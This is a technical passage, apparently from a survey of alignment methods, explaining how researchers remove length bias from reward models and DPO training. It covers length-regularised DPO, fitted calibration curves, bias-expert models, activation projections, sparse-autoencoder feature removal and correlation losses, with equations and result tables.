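Instead of correcting finished scores, developers can put the length term into the loss, so that the model learns with length already accounted for. Suppose the score that explains annotators' choices is the sum of a quality part and a length part:

$$r(q,x) = r_{\text{quality}}(q,x) + \rho\,\ell(x)$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, start from this assumption. They collect preference pairs that annotators judged by different criteria, and train a small reward model for each criterion to find pairs on which the criteria conflict. Length bias in these small models would distort the selection, so they subtract the length difference inside the loss:

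$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(q,x^+) - r(q,x^-) - \rho\,[\ell(x^+) - \ell(x^-)]\big)$$

When they use the trained model, they subtract $\rho$ times the length difference from the score gap once more.

The sign of the length term in the loss determines whether the reward model learns more or less of the preference for length. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens. That preference corresponds to a gap of 1 point, which an ordinary reward model would learn. If $\rho$ is 0.005, the length term is 0.5 points. When the loss subtracts this term, the model has to learn a gap of 1.5 to fit the same choices, and subtracting 0.5 again after training only brings the gap back to 1.0. If the loss adds the term instead, it accounts for half of the preference, and the model has to learn only the remaining 0.5.

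So if training reached the minimum of the loss with a flexible enough model, the double subtraction would change nothing. But Zhang and colleagues report worse results with $\rho$ = 0, and also with a very large $\rho$. One possible reason is that training stops early. A new model has no preference for length, so the subtraction makes it start out preferring short answers, and a short training run may not completely undo that. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured the quality of policies trained on the selected pairs, not the length bias of the small reward models.

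Length-regularised DPO has the sign the other way round. DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive their version from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a length penalty added:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(q,x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

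The policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward, write briefly and stay close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(q,x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

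$$r(q,x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid q)} + \alpha\,\ell(x) + \beta\log Z(q)$$

The last step is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The term with $Z(q)$ is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid q)} + \alpha\,\ell(x^+) - \alpha\,\ell(x^-)\right)$$

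The length term is now a bonus instead of a penalty because the formula describes the reward behind the annotators' choices, which includes their preference for length. The policy has to fit only what the length term doesn't explain.

The length term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, a pair gets a weight of 0.38 if its preferred answer is 50 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues compare this to a separate learning rate for each example.

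They tested the method with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets of human preferences. In HH, a collection of dialogues, the preferred replies average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Ordinary DPO turned these small differences into answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term brought the answers back close to the starting model's average length. With GPT-4 as judge and $\beta$ unchanged, win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result because the answers were much shorter and GPT-4 tends to favour long ones.

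The gains of up to 20% in the paper's abstract come from a different comparison. Park and colleagues compared regularised policies with ordinary DPO policies that wrote answers of the same average length. The regularised policies won more often, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. The ordinary policies wrote short answers because a large $\beta$ had kept them near the starting model, so they had also learned less of everything else. The length term is useful because it let developers train harder without getting long answers, but the extra training also contributed to the gain.

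Another experiment followed HH training over two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of a pass, ordinary DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate peaked. The regularised policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns the easy gain from length and then fails to learn subtler features. This is consistent with Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward models learned mostly from a small set of easy pairs.

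The correction did not carry over to new text. DPO's implicit reward is the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the formulas above. On the answers in the dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length, or a negative one when the penalty was strong. On answers that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward, even for the regularised policies.

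Part of that result comes from the measure itself. The log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. When a policy generates the text, it tends to pick tokens that training has made more likely, so the terms are positive on average and longer answers get larger totals. The result therefore overstates how much the policies had learned to favor length. It still shows that a low correlation on the training data is a poor guide to the text a policy will produce.

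*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training process causes length bias because it is sensitive to length. Its method changes how an answer's likelihood enters the loss instead of adding a length term. The paper reports that outputs became 10–40% shorter and performance improved.

A test by another group was less encouraging. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tried a linear length penalty on the reward model's scores and, separately, length-regularised DPO. They used iterative DPO, in which the policy writes pairs of answers, a reward model picks the better one of each pair, and DPO trains the policy on those choices before the next round. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge prefers the policy's answers after a statistical correction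 for length. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

| After four rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| Linear penalty | 12.19% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 13.07% | 1,613 | 6.80 |

The linear penalty shortened answers by about 1% and the regularised loss by about 6%. The differences in win rate are too small to interpret. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training of another method three times, its win rate ranged from 12.58% to 14.23%.

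They conclude that heuristic length control is often unstable, but they did little tuning. They compared three values of $\alpha$ after one round and kept the one with the shortest answers. Average lengths ranged from 1,406 to 1,433 characters, compared with 1,418 without a penalty, and the largest $\alpha$ produced the longest answers. A stronger penalty should shorten answers, so one round was probably too short to show the effect of each value. Both corrections were also baselines for their own method, which gave them less reason to look for the best settings.

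### Fitting the penalty to scored answers

A linear penalty has a fixed shape, and somebody has to guess its slope. Huang and colleagues estimate both from answers that the reward model has already scored. They call the approach post-hoc reward calibration. It uses no quality labels and leaves the reward model untouched. They assume that a score is the sum of an underlying calibrated reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on length, which they count in characters:

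$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell(x))$$

If long and short answers are equally good on average, then any difference between their average scores must be bias. The simpler of the two methods subtracts from each answer's score the average score of all answers of about the same length. Suppose one answer scores 4.0, and answers of its length average 3.5. Another scores 3.6, and answers of its length average 2.8. The corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the second answer now ranks higher because it beat the average for its length by more.

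Huang and colleagues count answers as "about the same length" if they are within $d$ characters of each other. If $d$ is too small, there are too few answers for a stable average, and if it is too large, the average includes lengths at which the bias is different. The second problem is worst at the ends of the range. Suppose the bias grows by 0.1 per 100 characters, the longest answer has 3,000 characters, and its neighbours are spread evenly between 2,600 and 3,000. Their average reflects the bias at 2,800 characters, which is 0.2 lower than the bias at 3,000.

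The other method, locally weighted regression, replaces the average with a short piece of a straight line. To find the expected score at a given length, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take a fixed fraction of all scored answers, those closest to that length. Where answers are sparse, the window widens by itself.
2. Give each of them a weight that falls with its distance from the target length.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length to the weighted points, and read off its value at the target length.
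4. Compare every answer's real score with the fitted one, reduce the weight of answers that lie far from the curve, and fit again. Repeating this a few times stops a few unusual answers from bending the curve.
5. Subtract the fitted score from each answer's real score.

In the example with 3,000 characters, the line follows the slope and gives the right value at the end of the range. The fitted values form a curve that can rise steeply for short answers and flatten for long ones, or fall if the reward model penalizes length. The scale and sign of the scores don't have to be known in advance. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers are enough to fit a usable curve.

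Huang and colleagues measured the absolute correlation between score and length on RewardBench, averaged over the 33 models. It was 0.293 for the original scores and 0.209 after the fixed penalty, which left some models with a preference for short answers. It was 0.039 after subtracting local averages and 0.023 after the regression, but these two figures are close to zero almost by construction, because they fitted the curve to the same answers they used to measure the correlation. A more informative result is that both methods reversed few preferences in models with little length bias and many in models with a lot. The fixed penalty did not follow this pattern reliably.

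The headline result, an average gain of 3.11 points in RewardBench accuracy, comes from applying the fixed penalty first and then the regression. Four of the 33 models got worse, the worst by about one point. In theory, applying the penalty first should make no difference, because subtracting a straight line from the scores lowers the fitted curve by exactly that line and leaves the final scores unchanged. Yet the combination did worse than the regression alone when the reward models ranked language models on AlpacaEval, so something besides the penalty, perhaps the width of the window, must have differed between the two versions.

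In the AlpacaEval test, both methods brought the reward models' rankings closer to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and to the ranking from AlpacaEval's own length-corrected judge. One corrected model's ranking had a correlation of 0.951 with Chatbot Arena. The win rates also changed less when the same language model was told to answer at length or to be concise.

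Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Choosing pairs by regression-corrected scores instead of the original scores raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama-3-8B and by about 7 for those based on Gemma-2-9B. DPO lowered the policies' average result on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but by less with corrected scores. The fixed penalty also helped on both measures, and Huang and colleagues call it a simple yet effective baseline.

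These corrections assume that length carries no information about quality. If long answers are better on average because they are more complete, the fitted curve includes that advantage, and subtracting it penalizes complete answers. The assumption may be close enough to the truth for chat answers. It is doubtful for mathematics, where a very short step often leaves out the reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues later applied both methods to a PRM, the PRM chose correct solutions less often than it did without correction.

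Huang and colleagues state the assumption for pairs of answers to the same question but fit the curve to answers to all questions together. The curve can then reflect differences between questions as well as length bias, as with questions A and B in the previous section. Subtracting it can penalize longer answers even if the reward model already prefers the shorter ones. Fitting the curve to each score's difference from the average for its question would avoid this, as long as each question has several scored answers.

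### Penalties that only make reasoning cheaper

Developers also subtract length terms because generating tokens takes time and money, so they may want shorter solutions even if the reward model has no length bias. The formula can be identical, but $\alpha$ has a different meaning. In debiasing, $\alpha$ estimates how much a token of padding adds to the score, so it should be zero for an unbiased model and negative for one that penalizes length. When the aim is to save money, the developer sets $\alpha$ according to how much accuracy a saved token is worth.

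Removing length bias is a different aim from favoring shorter steps. Suppose an unbiased PRM gives 0.90 to both a 40-token step and a copy of it lengthened to 120 tokens. A debiasing method should leave these scores tied, because there is no bias to remove. A penalty of 0.001 per token, meant to favor shorter steps, lowers them to 0.86 and 0.78.

The two aims also need different measures of success. Zheng and colleagues write that CoLD is not meant to shorten solutions indiscriminately, and warn that a model that strongly favours brevity may miss essential steps. Among the uncorrected PRMs they tested on solutions from Llama-3-70B, the Math-Shepherd PRM chose shorter solutions on average than EurusPRM-Stage1 (364 against 427) but was right less often (59.4% against 61.3%).

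In CoLD's sweep for Llama-3-70B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes the chosen solutions 14% shorter and lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points. A developer might well prefer the larger penalty to save readers time, but it saves no computation, because in best-of-16 the policy writes all sixteen solutions before the reward model picks one. To reduce computation, the penalty has to change what the policy writes.

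## Auxiliary models that estimate the length bias

An auxiliary model trained to estimate the length bias can be more flexible than a per-token penalty or Huang and colleagues' fitted curve. A per-token penalty assumes that the bias grows at the same rate for every answer to every question, but the bias may rise steeply for short answers and level off for long ones, or be stronger for some questions than for others. A token count also can't distinguish forty words of new reasoning from forty words of restatement, although a reward model may treat them differently. The fitted curve allows for a non-linear bias, but it is the same for all questions and depends only on the number of characters.

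No examples show length bias on its own, so the estimator has to learn it from the reward model's scores or from the preferences behind them, and both also reflect quality. Suppose that answers of 150 tokens score 2 points higher on average than answers of 50 tokens, with 1.2 points due to the longer answers being more complete and 0.8 due to the reward model scoring padding too highly. If the estimator captures only 0.5 points of the padding effect, subtracting its estimate leaves 0.3 points of bias in the score. If it captures all 2 points, subtraction removes the bias but also the credit for completeness. An estimator that reads the full text could predict the whole score, and subtracting its prediction would leave nothing.

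Every method therefore needs a restriction that keeps quality out of the estimate of length bias. Researchers developed the following methods for reward models that score whole answers.

### A small model that learns the easy patterns

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together on the same preference pairs. The main expert is a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and the bias expert is a BLOOMZ model with 560 million. They combine the two as a product of experts, which multiplies the models' predictions and rescales the result. If the main expert gives the preferred answer a probability $p_m$ of winning and the bias expert gives it $p_b$, the usual form of this technique for a pair of answers is

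$$P(x^+ \succ x^- \mid q) = \frac{p_m\,p_b}{p_m\,p_b + (1-p_m)(1-p_b)} = \sigma(\Delta_m + \Delta_b)$$

where $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_b$ are the score gaps between the two answers according to each expert. Multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the gaps.

The bias expert changes how much the main expert learns from each pair. At the start of training, the main expert gives both answers the same score, so an ordinary reward model would give every pair a weight of 0.50. If the bias expert scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, perhaps because that answer is longer, the weight drops to 0.12. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the weight rises to 0.88. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs that the bias expert gets wrong. Length-regularised DPO has a similar effect, but it uses a fixed bonus per token, while the bias expert learns the size of the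 bonus.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two gaps, so it would be just as low if the main expert learned length and the bias expert learned quality. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues make the bias expert smaller, give it a higher learning rate, and add random noise to the vectors that represent its input words. The noise obscures what the words mean but leaves their number unchanged. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learn mostly from a small set of easy pairs, so the expert with the higher learning rate may well learn length first.

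These restrictions don't guarantee that the bias expert learns only length, or that the main expert learns none of the length effect. A model with 560 million parameters can probably still detect formatting or tone through the noise, so the bias expert may learn features that annotators had good reason to value. The main expert can also learn some of the length effect if the bias expert learns too slowly. Shen and colleagues describe the bias expert's learning rate as typically three times the main expert's, but they used a rate only 1.6 times as high in their experiments.

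The bias expert is discarded after training, and the main expert alone scores answers. To check for remaining bias, scores were plotted against length for 4,000 answers from a policy fine-tuned on instructions. An ordinary reward model's scores rose strongly with length, while the main expert's were much more even across lengths. Policies trained against the main expert also reportedly improved regardless of answer length. The plots can't show whether the main expert still gives better answers higher scores, because random scores would also show no trend with length.

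### A curve fitted to length alone

An estimator that receives nothing but the length cannot learn the meaning of an answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use such an estimator in a method called FiMi-RM. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. This stage deliberately leaves the length bias in place so that there is something to fit.
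2. Freeze the reward model and train a small network $f$ to predict its scores from the number of tokens $\ell$. The network first turns the length into 32 numbers, much as language models encode the positions of words.
3. Train the reward model to keep its preferences but stop following $f$. The two models take turns, with eight training steps each.

The losses for fitting and debiasing are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\,\big|\rho\big(r,\, f(\ell)\big)\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r,\, f(\ell)\big)\big|$$

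where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over the answers in a training batch. Training on the left-hand loss changes only $f$, and training on the right-hand one changes only the reward model.

Pearson correlation measures linear relationships, but because $f$ can be any curve, correlating the score with $f(\ell)$ can also detect nonlinear relationships between score and length. The correlation is highest when $f(\ell)$ is the average score at each length, which Huang and colleagues' methods also estimate. Rescaling $f$ or flipping its sign doesn't change the absolute correlation, so the output of $f$ is not in the same units as the score and cannot simply be subtracted from it. Retraining the reward model avoids this problem. $f$ and the reward model must be trained in turns because a reward model that has lost one length pattern may have another. For example, its scores may stop rising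 with length overall but still be highest for medium-length answers, and $f$ can then learn that pattern.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line for answers shorter than about 100 tokens. For longer answers it was much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downwards. A fixed penalty per token fits such a curve poorly. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bias for short answers, but it takes 3 points off a 300-token answer that gained only 1 point from its length.

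Because $f$ receives only the length, it cannot measure the quality of an individual answer. But like Huang and colleagues' curve, it still reflects any real difference in average quality between short and long answers, so part of the flattening may come from long answers that ramble.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on human preferences between dialogue replies. They compared FiMi-RM with a linear penalty and with ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality and keeps only the quality output. People had preferred the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs.

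| Accuracy | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, longer preferred | Qwen, shorter preferred | Gemma, all pairs | Gemma, longer preferred | Gemma, shorter preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Linear penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

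FiMi-RM reduced the accuracy gap between pairs with a longer winner and pairs with a shorter winner from 23.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen and from 33.2 to 2.7 for Gemma, while overall accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy on pairs with a longer winner is not a real loss, because a model that only counted words would get all of those pairs right. This must explain some of the drop, but the test cannot show how much. If both kinds of pairs count equally, accuracy rises from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma, so the Gemma model seems to have learned something better in place of length. But as Lamparth and colleagues argue, scores on fixed test data cannot prove that a correction works.

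In best-of-8 selection, a more practical test, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model's answers from 68.3% without correction to 72.6% for Qwen, and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. The chosen answers also became shorter, falling from 148 to 125 tokens for Qwen and from 179 to 123 for Gemma. ODIN chose even shorter answers for Qwen (115 tokens) but had a lower win rate of 71.4%.

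One weakness of FiMi-RM is that it calculates the correlation over batches that mix answers to different questions. It therefore targets the pooled correlation rather than the within-prompt correlation that matters for selection, although the results for pairs show that it still changed choices between answers to the same question. The penalty is also noisy because the batches are small. With 16 pairs, or 32 answers, even two unrelated quantities have an average absolute correlation of about 0.14.

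### A different length effect for each question

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend partly on length, since some users explicitly ask for detail. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) base their method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* on this point. They argue that a request for a simple explanation of a topic calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy, and that existing corrections reduce accuracy because they suppress length equally for both.

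Their method, ALBM, adds three output layers to one language model. One produces a quality score $r_Q$, another a length score $r_L$, and the last reads only the question and produces a weight $g(q)$:

$$r(q,x) = r_Q(q,x) + g(q)\,r_L(q,x)$$

Suppose an answer and a padded copy both have a quality score of 1.0, but their length scores are 0.5 and 1.5. If $g$ is 0.1, their final scores are 1.05 and 1.15. If $g$ is 0.8, they are 1.4 and 2.2.

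The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{R} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{DR} + \lambda_2\Big(\big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\Big) + \lambda_3\,\big|w_Q^\top w_L\big|$$

$\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for the combined score, and $\mathcal{L}_{DR}$ adds the same loss for the quality score and the length score separately. The term in large brackets pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and makes the length score's correlation with length as high as possible. The last term makes the weights of the two output layers orthogonal (their dot product is zero).

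The length output uses the full hidden representation and is trained on preferences, so it could easily absorb quality that tends to come with length. Orthogonal weights give limited protection because the two scores can still be correlated. For example, if one output uses only the first number in the hidden representation and the other uses only the second, their weights are orthogonal, but both scores will rise with length if both numbers do. The separation therefore has to come mostly from the correlation term.

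Unlike the other methods, ALBM keeps the length score when it scores answers. This preserves useful length preferences, but it also brings back part of the bias wherever $g$ is large. In the example with $g$ = 0.8, the padded copy gains 0.8 points although its content is no better. The method adapts to the question, but its length score is trained to follow the token count whether or not the extra tokens are useful.

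Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the open chat model Vicuna-7B. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with balancing the training data by length. For each method, they measured the rank correlation between score and length, which depends on the order of the values, not their size.

| | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred |
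| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 62.2% | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% |

The other two corrections lowered accuracy by between 3 and 4.5 points, while ALBM raised it by 1 point. Bu and colleagues call pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and pairs in which the shorter one won "length-neutral". These labels depend on the vote, not the question, so a pair counts as length-sensitive even if the longer answer won because it was the only correct one. The table therefore can't show whether ALBM can distinguish questions that call for more detail from those that don't.

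In a separate experiment, Bu and colleagues tested this more directly, using forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. People's ratings correlated with length more strongly in some forums than in others, and ALBM's sensitivity to length matched these differences more closely than that of ODIN or the uncorrected model. This supports their argument, although four forums are a small sample.

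The accuracy gain mostly disappeared in other settings:

| Test | Accuracy, no correction → ALBM | Correlation with length, no correction → ALBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-static, dialogue replies | 63.4% → 65.1% | 0.66 → 0.32 |
| Stack, technical questions | 60.7% → 59.1% | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Trained from Llama-3-8B | 64.5% → 63.3% | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| Trained from Vicuna-13B | 63.3% → 62.9% | 0.27 → 0.22 |

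ALBM was more accurate than the other two corrections in all four tests, but less accurate than the uncorrected model in three of them. It also left a clear correlation with length each time. According to the paper, preliminary experiments showed that length hacking does not occur with all models and datasets, so a developer should check for length bias before accepting even this small loss of accuracy.

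### Reading the bias from the reward model's activations

A reward model that responds to verbosity must represent it somewhere in its hidden layers. Fein and colleagues use this to estimate the bias without training another network. They take the hidden representations of wordy and concise correct answers to the same GSM8K questions, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. After scaling the difference to length 1, they have a direction $p$ that points from concise to wordy. They then remove the part of each hidden representation that lies along this direction:

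$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

For a reward model with a linear last layer, this changes the score to

$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

The subtracted term is the bias estimate. The factor $p^\top h$ measures the answer's wordiness as represented inside the network, and $w^\top p$ is the number of points the reward model adds or takes away per unit of wordiness. If $p^\top h$ is 4 for a concise answer and 10 for a wordy one, and $w^\top p$ is −0.3, the reward model gives the wordy answer 1.8 points less because of its wordiness. The correction restores those 1.8 points. It therefore works whether the reward model penalises or rewards length, without anyone having to choose the sign.

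Both groups of answers are correct, so subtracting one average from the other should largely cancel out correctness. But the wordy versions were produced with an instruction to include more explanation and context, so the direction may represent thoroughness as well as padding.

This table shows how often each model preferred a correct GSM8K answer to an incorrect one, and its accuracy on RewardBench2, before and after the correction:

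| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | RewardBench2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 89.4% → 89.5% |

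The correction narrowed the gap between the results for concise and wordy answers in all five models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. It hardly affected the four newer models' accuracy on concise answers. DeBERTa's accuracy fell below 50% on both concise and wordy answers, which suggests that it had never learned to recognise a correct solution and had succeeded on wordy ones only because they were wordy.

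With the correction, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly degrade performance, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

The correction raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% on GSM8K questions that had not been used to find the direction. It also reduced the average absolute within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.007. The whole accuracy gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models averaged about 69.4% before and after the correction. Their within-prompt correlations had already been between −0.03 and 0.03, so there was little bias to remove.

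For the open-ended questions in AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues estimated a new direction. They sampled 64 answers to each of 293 questions and compared the two longest with the two shortest. The average absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four reward models, the answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2%, a significant loss. That model also had the largest drop on RewardBench2 among the newer models. The longest and shortest samples differ in content as well as length, so the direction probably included something the model had been using to judge quality.

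Huang and colleagues' calibration fits a correction to all questions together. In the same experiment, it reduced the average absolute pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096 and average accuracy fell to 61.2%.

Removing a single direction can also leave information about wordiness behind. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish wordy from concise answers by their hidden representations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured the chance that each classifier ranks a random wordy answer above a random concise one, which is 0.50 for guessing. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this chance fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction contained almost everything a linear classifier could use. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B,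 it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. The smaller model apparently represents wordiness along several directions, so its last layer can still use the others after one is removed.

### Removing individual features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to remove bias more precisely by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a hidden representation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then reconstructs the original from that list. The ones they used for Llama models turn each layer's 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

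SteerRM removes a preference for Markdown formatting, not for length. A language model wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without. For each feature, Sun and colleagues measured how much more active it was in the Markdown version and how consistent the difference was across pairs. They selected the ten features with the best combination of size and consistency, all from the first ten layers. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero, reconstructs the hidden representation and lets the model continue from there. The reward model's weights don't change.

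The identical wording keeps quality out of the estimate, but this is much harder to do for length. A longer answer must contain different or additional words, so the selected features could reflect content. Sun and colleagues suggest that their method, SteerRM, could extend to verbosity, but their only test outside formatting was on polite phrases. Adding such phrases to the wrong answers in 200 pairs lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

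On RM-Bench, the Markdown correction raised the accuracy of six Llama-based reward models by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the easy split, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and by 1.0 point where both answers have the same style. Overall accuracy rose by about half a point.

The gain on the hard split is weak evidence about length bias. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the right and wrong answers differ in Markdown in two of the split's three combinations and in level of detail in two, so a published average over all three can't show which bias a correction reduced.

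Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, subtracting the average difference between the hidden representations of Markdown and plain text at each layer. This reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to chance, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. Fein and colleagues' results count against such a general conclusion, since their correction also uses an average difference and mostly preserved accuracy. However, they remove only as much of the direction as an answer contains, and they do so just before the model computes the score. Sun and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every answer, even one without Markdown, and did so in earlier layers. This may have pushed plain answers into states the reward model had never encountered, which would explain the drop in accuracy even if effective debiasing doesn't require sparse features.

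SteerRM can also remove too much. Sun and colleagues removed ten features from the Tulu reward model that they had found in a Skywork model. Accuracy on the hard split rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, compared with 44.2% when they removed Tulu's own features. But accuracy on pairs with the same style fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, while removing Tulu's own features lowered it only to 73.6%. A preference for Markdown gives neither answer an advantage in those pairs, so the loss of about 10 points means that the Skywork features contributed to how Tulu scored content.

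## Training losses that make the score independent of length

The methods in the previous section estimate the length bias and then take it out. Developers can also skip the estimate and make independence from length part of the training goal. They keep the loss that teaches the reward model preferences and add a term that is large when the score varies with length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,D(r,\ell)$$

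Here $D$ measures how strongly the scores depend on length, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that dependence relative to a poor fit to the preferences. A PRM would use its cross-entropy loss in place of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$. This method doesn't require an estimate of how many points a token adds, or knowledge of whether the model favours long or short text. The choice of $D$ matters because each measure misses some kinds of dependence.

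### Correlation losses

The simplest choice is the Pearson correlation. For $n$ answers in a training batch, with average score $\bar r$ and average length $\bar\ell$, it is

$$\rho(r,\ell) = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}}$$

If steps of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens get scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation $\rho$ between length and score is 0.95. Adding $|\rho|$ to the loss trains the model to reduce this correlation while still fitting the labels.

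A model with one output then faces a conflict. If annotators favour long answers, using length helps it fit their votes, but the new term penalises that. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, resolve the conflict with two output layers, or heads, that read the same hidden representation. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_L) + \lambda_L\Big(\big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,\big|w_Q^\top w_L\big|$$

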